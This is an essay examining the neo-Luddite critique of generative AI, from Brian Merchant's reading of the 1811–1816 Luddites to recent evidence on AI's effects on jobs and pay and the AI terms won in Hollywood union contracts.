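# The Neo-Luddite Critique of Generative AI and Its Effects on Workers

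## The Luddites and Brian Merchant's reading of them

Neo-Luddite critics of generative AI are a loose school of writers, organisers and workers who believe that people should judge a technology by what it does to workers and who controls it, and should refuse it if necessary. Generative AI systems learn from large collections of human work and produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. The critics worry chiefly about displacement, the loss of jobs or paid work to machines, and deskilling, the splitting or simplifying of work so that it needs less skill and employers can pay less for it. They take their name from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and about 1816 in disputes over wages, quality and control of their trades. The best-known statement of the view is *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a history of the Luddites by the American technology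 journalist Brian Merchant, who also writes a newsletter of the same name.

Merchant came to the subject as a reporter. In *Blood in the Machine*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, he recalls that critical stories about technology companies drew accusations of Luddism, and that when he looked into the word he found an organised movement with a case to make. Samantha Floreani (2023), in *Justice, death or revenge*, treats the objection to using "Luddite" to mean technophobe as central to Merchant's book.

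### The trades and their machines

Luddism covered several kinds of dispute that mostly existed independently of each other, as the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) pointed out in *The Machine Breakers*, but the authorities treated it as one phenomenon. A report from the period, reproduced in History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*, lists a different hated machine for each region: wide frames in Nottinghamshire, steam looms in Lancashire, and gig mills and shearing machinery in Yorkshire.

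The rising began among the stocking knitters of the East Midlands. They worked at home on the stocking frame, a hand-driven knitting machine already two centuries old, which made a good stocking in one shaped piece. Wide frames arrived in 1776. According to Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*, these had more needles in a row and made a broader fabric, which workers cut to shape and sewed into garments. These "cut-ups" took less time and skill to make, and knitters earned less for them. Merchant told the interviewer Jon Bateman, in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), that the seam also made a cut-up stocking fall apart much sooner.

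Other grievances had nothing to do with new machines. The law required a seven-year apprenticeship, but the hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, were using "colts" who had not served one, according to a Murray State University history of the rising. Most knitters paid rent on their frames. Some hosiers paid wages in goods instead of money, a practice called truck. One knitter who was owed £2 8s. received cloth and buttons priced at £2 12s. 6d. but could sell them for only 10s. 6d., according to the website Luddite Bicentenary (2011). Trade was also poor. The University of Nottingham attributes the knitters' distress to overproduction, a war that hindered exports, and a fashion for trousers instead of hose and breeches.

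Weavers were far more numerous, and they had recently benefited from machinery. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024) explain how in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. People wove the cheap yarn by hand at home, and from about 1780 to 1800 handloom weavers prospered. The work was easy to learn, so thousands joined them, and then pay fell. *A Real and Un-Automated Horse*, a review of Merchant's book in the Cleveland Review of Books, quotes his figures for a Lancashire weaver, who earned 25 shillings a week in 1800 and 14 in 1811. Merchant himself says that few power looms were running when the anger began. They were more a threat than a competitor at that point, so this early fall in pay probably owed more to a crowded trade and the war than to the looms.

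The cloth finishers of Yorkshire, known as croppers or shearmen, raised the nap of woven woollen cloth and cut it smooth with heavy hand shears. They were a small, highly skilled and well-organised group. The gig mill raised the nap and the shearing frame cut it, so together the two machines did most of the work croppers were paid for.

### Petitions, hammers and troops

Workers in these trades tried the law first. Knitters petitioned Parliament in 1778 for a bill to regulate their wages. Statutes on apprenticeship and quality were still in force in the early 1800s, but by Merchant's account manufacturers ignored them and told Parliament that times had changed. Cloth workers asked Parliament to enforce the rules, set a minimum wage and stop employers paying in goods instead of money. Parliament refused, and in 1809 it repealed the old protections in the woollen trade. It also rejected repeated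 proposals for a minimum wage for weavers, according to a review of E. P. Thompson's work in The New York Review of Books. Workers could not lawfully organise either. At the end of the 1790s Parliament had banned combinations, and with them collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates pay and conditions with an employer for all the workers it represents.

Frame-breaking under the name of Ludd started near Nottingham on 11 March 1811. Attacks continued almost nightly in the surrounding villages for several weeks, and no one was arrested. Ned Ludd, the supposed leader, was probably a legend. In the story, he was an apprentice who smashed his machine after a whipping and fled to the forest. His followers usually wrote to an owner first, demanding that he take down the machines, and broke them at night if he did not. Merchant stresses that they chose their targets, breaking wide frames,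 gig mills and shearing frames but leaving alone the hand looms and other equipment that the trades had used for generations.

Many of the machines the Luddites targeted were in cottages. *Why did the Luddites protest*, from the National Archives, reproduces a poster offering a £200 reward. The poster describes how armed, masked men entered the house of George Ball, a framework knitter at Lenton, struck him, and broke five stocking frames.

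The government sent troops, which Hobsbawm puts at 12,000, far more than the army Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. He adds that nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on a single Luddite. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. That April George Mellor, a young Yorkshire cropper, led more than a hundred men against Rawfolds Mill, where the owner had posted armed guards inside, and at least two of the attackers died. Mellor and a few others then ambushed and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, which cost the movement much of its public sympathy. They were hanged for it at York, and more men were hanged within days for their part in the attacks. The main rising was over by 1813, though outbreaks continued for some years.

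### Merchant's argument

Merchant draws a general thesis about technology from this history. He begins with the machines, which he thinks were often crude. The wide frame, a broader version of an old device, let hosiers use less-trained workers to make inferior goods and sell them at prices skilled knitters could not match. A machine could therefore ruin a craftsman even if its work was worse than his. Merchant relies heavily on this point when he turns to generative AI, because it means that mistakes in a system's output do not show that the workers it competes with are safe.

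In Merchant's account, the factory was new. Owners with capital could put many workers under one roof and one overseer, set their hours, and hire children or the desperate to run the machines. Merchant says the Luddites most hated having to "stand at their command". He also says the early manufacturers treated new machinery as a reason why old rules no longer bound them. He thinks this legal trick has lasted, and compares it with Uber's handling of taxi regulations.

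Merchant argues that things could have gone differently. Workers of the time proposed a minimum wage and a tax on machine-made cloth, with part of the money going to support workers, and they asked employers to introduce machinery gradually. He also suggests that machinery could have been installed in the existing small workshops under the workers' control. If such options were available, then the factory system as it developed was a political outcome, decided by who had power in 1811 rather than by the technology. He concludes that the question to ask about any new machine is how much democratic say workers have over its use.

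Some steps in the argument are weaker than others. "Crude" fits the wide frame but not the spinning machinery, which cut labour by more than 99 percent. The factory explains the unrest in Yorkshire and Lancashire better than in Nottingham, where knitters still worked from home and fought over frame rents, payment in goods and shoddy products. Merchant's picture of life before the factory, with a working week of about thirty hours and breaks in the garden, is also hard to reconcile with those knitters' situation. Hobsbawm quotes the town clerk of Nottingham, who wrote in 1814 that most firms rented out the frames and through them gained "entire control of their workmen". Nobody tried the alternatives at scale, and Merchant concedes that worker-run shops might not have matched the factories' output.

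The evidence is also limited, because the Luddites left little besides threatening letters. Historians depend on magistrates, newspapers and stories handed down, and Merchant builds scenes from the oral histories. When he has Mellor realize that the owners, not the machines, were the problem, he is reconstructing what a cropper in Mellor's position might have thought.

### Hobsbawm, Thompson and the other Luddisms

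Merchant's reading goes back to Hobsbawm's essay, which was written against historians who saw machine-breaking as blind frenzy. Hobsbawm described much of it as "collective bargaining by riot". Scattered workers with no strike fund could not easily stop production or keep others from taking their places, and breaking frames did both. Colliers burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise, though nobody supposes they objected to the machinery itself. Hobsbawm found that workers were similarly indifferent to new machines that did them no harm. Printers, for example, made little trouble over power presses after 1815. He also thought machine-breaking worked better than its reputation suggested. The Wiltshire shearmen's attacks of 1802 delayed mechanisation there, and threshing machines did not return on the old scale after farm labourers wrecked them in 1830.

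In *The Making of the English Working Class*, E. P. Thompson (1963) set out to rescue "the Luddite cropper", among others, from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He argued that people's actions should not be judged only by later events, and that studying lost causes might reveal evils that still need curing. Merchant's project rests on this moral argument. But Thompson also criticized historians who search the period for forerunners of modern concerns, and Merchant runs some risk of doing the same when he calls the Luddites hackers and early advocates of working from home.

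Two other recent authors extend the argument. In *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), Gavin Mueller follows workers' resistance to machinery through later industrial history and urges the left to slow technological change instead of waiting for automation to free people. In *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025), Jathan Sadowski adds a method that combines the mechanic's knowledge of how a system works and the Luddite's concern with whom it serves and when to take it apart.

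Merchant's reading differs from the neo-Luddism of the 1990s. In "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" (1990), Chellis Glendinning denied being against technology as such, but called for dismantling many technologies, including nuclear power, genetic engineering, television and computers. Kirkpatrick Sale, whose *Rebels Against the Future* (1995) also retold the Luddite story, treated industrial civilisation as the enemy and smashed a computer on stage. Glendinning and Sale largely blamed the kind of technology. Merchant blames its ownership and the terms of work, and could in principle welcome the same machine under different management.

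According to a review of Merchant's book on the blog LibrarianShipwreck, "Luddism" now means both a historical movement and a general critique of technology, and today's Luddite clubs use it in the looser sense. Merchant could be wrong about the croppers of 1812 and still be right about illustrators now, or the reverse.

### Did the Luddites accept machinery on fair terms?

The Yorkshire shearmen are the hard case for the claim that the Luddites bore no grudge against new machines. Hobsbawm did much to establish that claim for the Midland knitters, but he lists the shearmen's campaigns among the few widespread movements that did aim at machinery. He thinks these campaigns lasted longer because the shearmen kept much of their control over hiring even after some of the work was mechanized.

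His explanation is that the goal was the same everywhere. In the West of England around 1800, weavers organised against extra workers entering their trade and shearmen organised against machines, but both wanted control of the labour market. That explains the finishers' motive, but they still opposed the shearing frame itself. A wide frame still needed a knitter, so knitters and employers could argue about a proper rate for working it. The shearing frame left most croppers with little to ask for except delay or compensation, which is roughly what gradual introduction and a tax on machine-made cloth would have provided.

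The popular claim that the Luddites were not against machines holds for Nottingham but needs qualifying for Yorkshire. The neo-Luddite test fits this history better because it allows for refusing a machine. But its defenders then have to justify refusing a machine that does the job, and they cannot always object, as the Nottingham Luddites did about stockings, that the product is shoddy.

### Who gained from the Industrial Revolution?

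A more familiar objection is that the Luddites lost and everybody's descendants were better for it. Cloth became cheap, and living standards eventually rose far beyond anything a handloom weaver had known. Merchant's defenders answer that "eventually" covers a very long time. The usual figures come from Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, which takes its title from Friedrich Engels's account of workers' poverty in the 1840s:

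| Britain | Rise in output per worker | Rise in average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen estimates that over the earlier period labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent towards 50 percent, while capital's share more than doubled from 20 percent. Wages began to catch up only around 1840, when a weaver who had been twenty in 1806 was fifty-four.

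Other economic historians dispute this. Allen himself notes that Gregory Clark finds much faster wage growth. Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, uses Allen's wage data but finds a smaller gap between output and wages. Crafts calculates that output grew by 39 percent, not 46, and that wages grew by 18 percent, not 12, when adjusted with Allen's own cost-of-living index. On these figures, output grew about twice as fast as wages, rather than nearly four times as fast.

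Crafts's larger correction is to Allen's measure of labour's share, which is the average wage divided by output per worker. Both should be measured in the prices of what the economy produces, but Allen had to use the prices of what workers bought. Cotton cloth and other exports were getting cheaper much faster than workers' purchases, so when Crafts uses output prices, labour's share hardly changes and profits grow mainly at the expense of landowners' rents. Population was also growing more than twice as fast as the older economy could have supported without wages falling, so even a small gain in wages looks respectable. Crafts warns economists against using the period as a model of what AI might do to labour's share.

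If Crafts is right, the neo-Luddite critics should stop saying that owners took the gains from workers as a class, but the case of the Luddite trades does not depend on that claim. Acemoglu and Johnson find that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and they call the collapse incontrovertible whatever the national averages show. Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* connects the collapse directly to the spread of power looms, which made cloth cheaper while the weavers fell into poverty and unemployment. Thompson had already warned against settling the matter by averages, because people could consume a little more and still lose their independence, their security and the customs of their trade. He thought this had happened to most English workers between 1790 and 1840.

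It is harder to say whether a gentler route existed, and the economists only partly support Merchant. In Allen's model, the high profits of the early decades paid for the investment that later raised wages, so inequality was part of how growth happened. A tax on machine-made cloth might have fed displaced croppers but also slowed that investment. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on power. They argue that workers benefit from technology when it creates new tasks for them, or enough hiring elsewhere, and when they can bargain for a share of the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and unions had been illegal for a quarter of a century. On their view, the demands Parliament rejected before 1811 addressed a real obstacle, though no one can now work out what the economy would have lost by granting them.

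## How generative AI affects workers, and what the evidence shows

Merchant expects generative AI to harm workers much as the wide frame harmed knitters, by doing a worse job more cheaply. If its output is good enough, or a manager thinks it is, an employer can use it to cut staff, lower rates, speed up the work or discourage workers from asking for more, even if it does not match the work of a translator or a programmer. In an interview with Charter, a publication about the workplace, Merchant described the threat as a "set of logics" that AI gives to management, more than a mass wipe-out of jobs.

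The Luddite Lab, a project of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), takes a harder line. DAIR says the project grew out of dozens of conversations with union members in fields such as journalism, entertainment and nursing. It supplies unions with case studies and primers, including *Myths About Generative AI, Productivity, and Job Displacement*. According to a statement on DAIR's *Luddite Lab worker resource hub*, AI is displacing workers although it cannot do their jobs "even to a sufficient quality", and firms are cutting staff to save money and to brag about being AI-first. This claim is riskier than Merchant's because it could become false if AI improves.

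### What workers told Merchant

In 2025 Merchant began *AI Killed My Job*, a series of first-hand accounts. By December it had covered tech workers, translators, artists and copywriters, as Willison noted in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (2025). Merchant had invited people affected by AI to write in, and hundreds did. Their stories are good evidence of how the harm happens but not of how often, since a translator with plenty of work had little reason to reply.

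Some contributors lost their jobs in layoffs at companies with "AI-first" strategies, including CrowdStrike and Dropbox. It is hard to know what part AI played in such layoffs. Critics call it "AI washing" when a firm blames AI for layoffs it wanted for other reasons, and Merchant told Charter that employers use AI to justify cuts whether or not it can do the work.

Merchant's main example is Klarna, a payments company that announced a move to replace 700 call-centre workers with AI. Months later its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality. The company kept the chatbot but began a pilot to hire people for customer support again, as gig workers. Merchant sees this as replacing salaried staff with cheaper and less secure labour. Another reading is that Klarna overestimated its software and partly corrected the mistake. Both readings can be true, and in either case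 the people who answer Klarna's customers ended up with worse terms.

The charge of AI washing is awkward for the critics, though. If a firm would have made the cuts anyway, AI did not cause them, and keeping AI out would not have saved the jobs. The critics' best reply is that the excuse makes cuts easier to carry out, because investors and remaining staff may accept cuts presented as progress when they would have resisted the same cuts presented as cost-saving. That is plausible, but an outsider can rarely tell which cuts needed the excuse.

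Most of the tech workers Merchant heard from still had their jobs. They described managers who used AI to justify a faster pace, which lowered quality and took away the parts of the job people had enjoyed. One Google worker watched colleagues add AI-generated code to important infrastructure. Google replied that its engineers follow rigorous review and security standards. A separate eight-month study, described in Harvard Business Review and excerpted in beSpacific's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (2026), also found that AI tools "consistently intensified" work.

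The threat of automation can also give employers leverage, even if they never carry it out. In Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), Garrison Lovely argues that automation weakens workers' bargaining power as well as saving on wages. Lovely traces this argument to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, who valued machinery partly as a check on idle or dishonest workers. Survey work by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues suggests that workers learn what AI can do by using it, and form beliefs about displacement well before anyone loses a job. Workers who expect to be replaced may well ask for less, but this harm is especially hard to document because the evidence would be demands they never made.

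Lower rates usually come with deskilling. Merchant points out that firms still need people to check AI output, edit it and "duct tape" it to existing systems, and says that employers take the chance to call this work unskilled and pay less for it. One of the twelve copywriters in his series had expected a full career, with work to offer other people, but was "relegated to someone who edits AI".

### A translator's day

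A hypothetical translator does 2,500 words a day at 12 cents a word. Her client then switches to machine translation and pays her 4 cents a word to correct it. She can correct 5,000 words a day, but would still earn a third less than before.

| | Translating | Correcting at 4 cents | Correcting at 6 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per day | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Translator's daily income | $300 | $200 | $300 |
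| Client's cost per word | 12 cents | 4 cents | 6 cents |
| Orders needed to keep every job | unchanged | double | double |

The translator now handles twice as many words and earns a third less. The client's cost per word has fallen by two thirds, ignoring the price of the software. If every translator handles twice the volume and orders stay the same, the trade needs only half as many translators. Orders would have to double to keep them all employed.

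Economists would reply that orders may well double. At a third of the old price, people will pay for translations that they used to do without, and they benefit too. Fortune (2026) describes research finding that exports through eBay rose by 17.5 percent when the site introduced automatic translation of its listings. If orders for corrected translations tripled, the trade would employ 50 percent more people than before.

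Critics can accept all of this and still object to the rate of 4 cents a word. If orders double, every translator keeps her job but earns $200 a day, while clients get twice as many words for two thirds of their old bill. At 6 cents, clients would still save half on each word and translators would lose no income. The split depends on who sets the rate, not on the software, and a freelancer dealing with a large agency usually doesn't set it.

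A higher rate would mean less work, however. Suppose that orders would double at 4 cents, and that a given percentage change in price always changes orders by the same percentage. At 6 cents, orders would grow by only about 55 percent, enough to employ 77 of every 100 translators. Together those 77 would earn more than all 100 would at 4 cents, but the other 23 would have no work. Translators who controlled the rate would still have to choose between pay and jobs, or find a way to share the work.

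### Rank and opinion

Views of AI at work differ by rank and occupation, according to a 2026 analysis by Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers. People at director level and above wrote about AI most favourably, as Merchant reported in *Why office workers are turning against AI* (2026), and sales managers were positive by about two to one. At the other extreme, 98 percent of insurance claims adjusters' comments on AI between June 2025 and May 2026 were critical, compared with 53 percent across all jobs, Claims Journal (2026) reported. In 2019, 81 percent of the reviews that mentioned AI were positive.

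Merchant concludes that people's feelings about AI at work depend on how much power they have there. He argues that people like it only if they have a say in when to use it and are secure enough not to fear replacement or surveillance. He adds that bosses can experiment with little risk, whereas an accountant or a support worker has to answer for the machine's errors. The critical comments partly support his conclusion. Fear of replacement was the most common complaint but made up only 20 percent of them; 14 percent were about having AI tools forced on people, and 10 percent were about the use of AI for surveillance or for communicating with staff.

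The pattern doesn't fit the thesis neatly, because software engineers and recruiters also leaned positive, and most of them manage no one. Merchant could say that engineers have more control over their tools, which is probably true, but "power" might then describe any group that happens to be content. Competent management also seems to matter. The AIDE Institute, which researches how companies adopt AI, found that 27.5 percent of AI-related reviews were negative at firms whose leaders talked about AI more than they delivered, compared with 7.2 percent at firms that put delivery first, according to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026). In Glassdoor's analysis, 9 percent of the complaints were that the employer was moving too slowly on AI. Reviewers, like Merchant's correspondents, are self-selected, so none of these figures measures opinion in the workforce as a whole.

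### Jobs and pay among employees

Payroll records avoid that problem. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payroll for many US employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks.

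Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 against 110). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread displacement. Employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

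The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Merchant's series would tend to miss this harm, since people who never got a first job have no job loss to describe. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more as an aid, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Base pay has barely changed, which counts against the claim that rates are falling, at least for salaried staff, although base pay excludes bonuses.

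It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than causal estimates. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In a plain-language summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up. A popular alternative explanation is that high interest rates reduced hiring. They responded to it in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), and they now add that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

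The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and journalism. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the tools arrived. They found no effect on average earnings or hours, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent.

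Work did change in other ways. Among chatbot users, 85 percent put the time they saved into other tasks. Where employers actively promoted the tools, about 17 percent of users took on entirely new tasks, such as reviewing AI output. Users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. This is not what one would expect from deskilling. The Danish findings do not settle the complaint about pace, because recorded hours do not measure how hard people worked.

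### Why the American and Danish results differ

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment fell in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, but it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use as at those that did. If AI were taking over junior work, one would expect the firms using it to cut early-career jobs more.

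These findings could be reconciled in several ways. Something other than AI may have hit junior office jobs in both countries. Firms may be holding back on hiring because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they have introduced it. Firms that adopt AI may also win business from rivals that do not, so that jobs disappear at the rivals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that both anticipation and knock-on effects of this kind can complicate comparisons between adopters and non-adopters. Adoption is also hard to measure. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also find junior employment falling, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). They identify adopting firms by the AI skills mentioned in job advertisements, but Humlum and Vestergaard question how well such advertisements capture actual use of chatbots.

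Timing matters too. The Danish records end eighteen months before the American ones, and AI improved a great deal in between.

If expectations are driving the fall in hiring, the Danish result strengthens Merchant's argument, because managers would be responding to AI before it had replaced anyone. AI washing would look much the same in the data. Payroll records do not depend on the reasons a firm gives, so false excuses cannot inflate the job losses they show, but the records also cannot show why a firm stopped recruiting. False excuses can more easily inflate counts of layoffs that employers blame on AI. A US Senate bill described in International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* would make major companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The count would be useful, but it would still depend on each company's own account of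 its motives.

### Freelancers and call centres

Neither study covers the people at the centre of Merchant's series very well. The American sample includes only full-time employees, and the eleven Danish occupations do not include translators or illustrators. Many translators and illustrators freelance, and a client can drop a freelancer or cut the rate from one job to the next.

Data from online freelancing platforms show an early drop in demand for some kinds of work. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, published in Management Science, found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 percent relative to posts for manual-skill jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's release. The analysis covered 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Fewer posts also meant more competition for each one, which might push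 the translator in the example from 6 cents down to 4. The decline seems to have continued. Project postings on Upwork fell by 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation during 2025, according to an analysis of 2.2 million postings reported in The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*.

Effects on the freelancers themselves look smaller. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* found that those in more exposed occupations had 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings after the new AI tools came out in 2022. Earnings fell more than contracts, which suggests that each contract paid less. A study of 312,143 freelancers, described by Knowledge at Wharton, found that total earnings and contracts on a platform held steady even as established freelancers submitted 51 to 62 percent fewer bids.

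Researchers disagree about which workers are hurt most. The Brookings researchers found especially large losses among experienced freelancers, while the University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* reports the sharpest decline in short jobs and jobs for people with little experience. It also found growing demand for machine learning, chatbot development and some creative writing and video work. This supports the economists' point about new demand, though a proofreader cannot easily move into machine learning.

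AI may move call-centre jobs between countries as well as eliminate them. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when software reduces language barriers. AI could then help workers abroad get jobs that people in richer countries lose, and the result of the neo-Luddite test would differ for each group.

Fortune reported that some economists expect AI to raise productivity and then employment, while others think AI's weaknesses will keep call centres in business. The second view is less reassuring for call-centre workers because it holds only until the software improves.

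### If AI is better than good enough

As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Luddite Lab's claim that AI cannot do the job to a sufficient standard is becoming hard to defend for work of this kind.

Merchant's claim still holds, because a worker can lose a job to a good machine at least as easily as to a poor one. Bad output harms customers along with workers, and customers' complaints can bring people back, as happened in part at Klarna. But if the output is good, customers want it, and the public loses more by refusing it. The critics then lose customers' support and have to argue about pay and control alone, like the Yorkshire croppers, who faced a machine that did the work well enough. They do have more to argue over, because a more productive machine creates a larger gain from which to compensate people.

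Past averages also become a poor guide as AI agents improve. Christos Makridis, of Arizona State University, found that employment rose by about 3.6 percent for each standard deviation of exposure in sectors where AI mainly assists people. In sectors where AI can act more independently, he found slower wage growth and no significant change in employment. An agent that completes a day's work unaided could move a programmer from the favourable group to the less favourable one. It could equally make an experienced engineer who directs several agents more valuable, while the firm stops hiring juniors. So far, the payroll data fit the second possibility better.

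Merchant's own forecast is more likely to be proved wrong than the critique as a whole. Merchant wrote in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) that instead of replacing tens of millions of workers, AI is "mostly making them miserable". Employment data up to June 2026 are consistent with the claim that AI has not replaced workers on that scale, but they reflect what employers did with earlier and weaker systems. Speed-up, surveillance and low rates for correcting machine output are complaints of people who still have work. If agents replace many of those people, the harm will be greater than Merchant expected, and a fair rate for correcting machine translations will do little for translators once the text no longer needs correcting.

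## Strikes, artists' campaigns and Luddite clubs

Screenwriters were among the first workers to bargain over generative AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days in 2023 against the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the major studios. Much of the dispute was about pay and streaming, but the guild also demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not treat AI-generated text as source material, and that they not train AI on members' work. The studios at first offered only yearly meetings about new technology.

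Writers worried that studios would generate a first draft with AI and then hire a writer only to revise it, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). Revision pays much less than original work.

WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that under the contract that ended the strike, AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar work. If a company gives a writer an unpublished AI draft, it must tell her where the draft came from and treat her as the first writer of the screenplay. She can use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot make her use it.

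A studio can therefore still generate a screenplay, but this does not reduce the writer's fee. A similar clause would have helped the translator in the earlier example.

None of these AI terms obliges a studio to hire a writer, but other parts of the contract do for series. The WGA summary of the 2023 deal lists a minimum of three writers for a season of up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for thirteen or more, unless one person writes every episode. The guild wanted these minimums because writers' rooms were shrinking, which had little to do with AI. They may still protect more jobs from AI than the AI clauses do, because a studio must hire the minimum number of writers even if software speeds up the work.

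The guild did not win its demand on training and only reserved the right to argue that training AI on scripts breaks the contract or the law. The 2026 contract runs until May 2030. According to the WGA summary, it adds a requirement that companies tell the guild in writing if they license scripts, or the films and shows made from them, to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the company does not have to agree to pay.

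The guild's main concern in 2026 was its health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry had shrunk and writers had fewer jobs. The guild does not blame AI for this, but the loss of jobs shows the limit of what the 2023 strike could win, since a contract can set the price of a script but cannot make studios order more of them.

### Actors and their digital replicas

The performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in the same year. Its members feared that a studio would scan an actor once and never need to hire her again. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios wanted to scan background performers, pay them for half a day, and use the replicas for any purpose. The AMPTP, in its *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers*, accused the union of distorting its position and said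 the alliance's current proposal required specific consent to create a replica and to use it. The two accounts may describe different stages of the talks.

The final terms, set out in SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), require a producer to give an actor 48 hours' notice before making a digital replica with her participation. The actor must sign her consent separately from the rest of her contract. If the producer uses the replica in scenes that would have taken her three days to perform, the producer generally owes her three days' pay. She gets nothing extra if her existing fee would have covered the work, or if she also performs in the scene.

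Requiring consent protects actors less than it seems to, because a producer can refuse to hire someone who will not agree to a replica. SAG-AFTRA conceded this in *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, but pointed out that producers had already made scanning a condition of work, only less openly, and that actors would now at least know before they took the job. Merchant's point about power applies here, because a star can probably refuse the scan and keep the part, while an extra probably can't.

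Video game performers, also members of SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in July 2024 against companies including Activision, Electronic Arts and Epic Games over the use of AI, as Kim (2025) reported in *Screen Actors Guild Reaches Tentative Deal With Video Game Firms*. The union suspended the strike in June 2025, after nearly eleven months, and 95 percent of those voting approved the contract. According to ScreenHub's *SAG-AFTRA has ratified its 2025 Video Game Agreement*, pay rose immediately by about 15 percent. Under the contract, companies must get consent for digital replicas and disclose their use, and performers can suspend their consent during a strike.

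The right to suspend consent to the use of a digital replica during a strike helps keep the strike effective. Without it, an employer could use a replica that a voice actor helped make to replace her more easily than with any strikebreaker.

Film and television actors gained a similar protection in 2026. The terms below come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Residuals are payments for the reuse of a performance.

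| Use of AI | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from a film's own footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Replica the producer did not make | Consent required, pay open to negotiation | Day performer's rate as a minimum, plus residuals where a live actor would earn them |
| Replica used to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
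| Replica used during a strike | No specific rule | Banned where its use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Wholly artificial performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Must also bring "significant additional value" |

The last row concerns characters such as Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" who resembles no identifiable person. Observers had expected SAG-AFTRA to demand that producers using such characters pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. The studios would not consider this "Tilly Tax", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. English textile workers had proposed a similar tax on machine-made cloth, which was also rejected.

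The union instead accepted a clause that requires a producer to show that the artificial performer adds something that neither a human nor a human's digital replica could. If the producer breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than an actor's pay, which makes a violation a bigger financial risk. Suppose an actor would cost $50,000 and an artificial performer $5,000. If damages stopped at the actor's pay, a producer that lost its case would be only $5,000 worse off than if it had hired the actor, and a producer that nobody challenged would save $45,000.

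The contract does not define "significant additional value". SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told TheWrap that the uncertainty will deter studios. It could also work against the union, since the first arbitrator to interpret the phrase may read it in the studios' favor. Members approved the contract with 91.4 percent of the vote, Screen Daily reported, compared with 78 percent in 2023.

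### The Politico case

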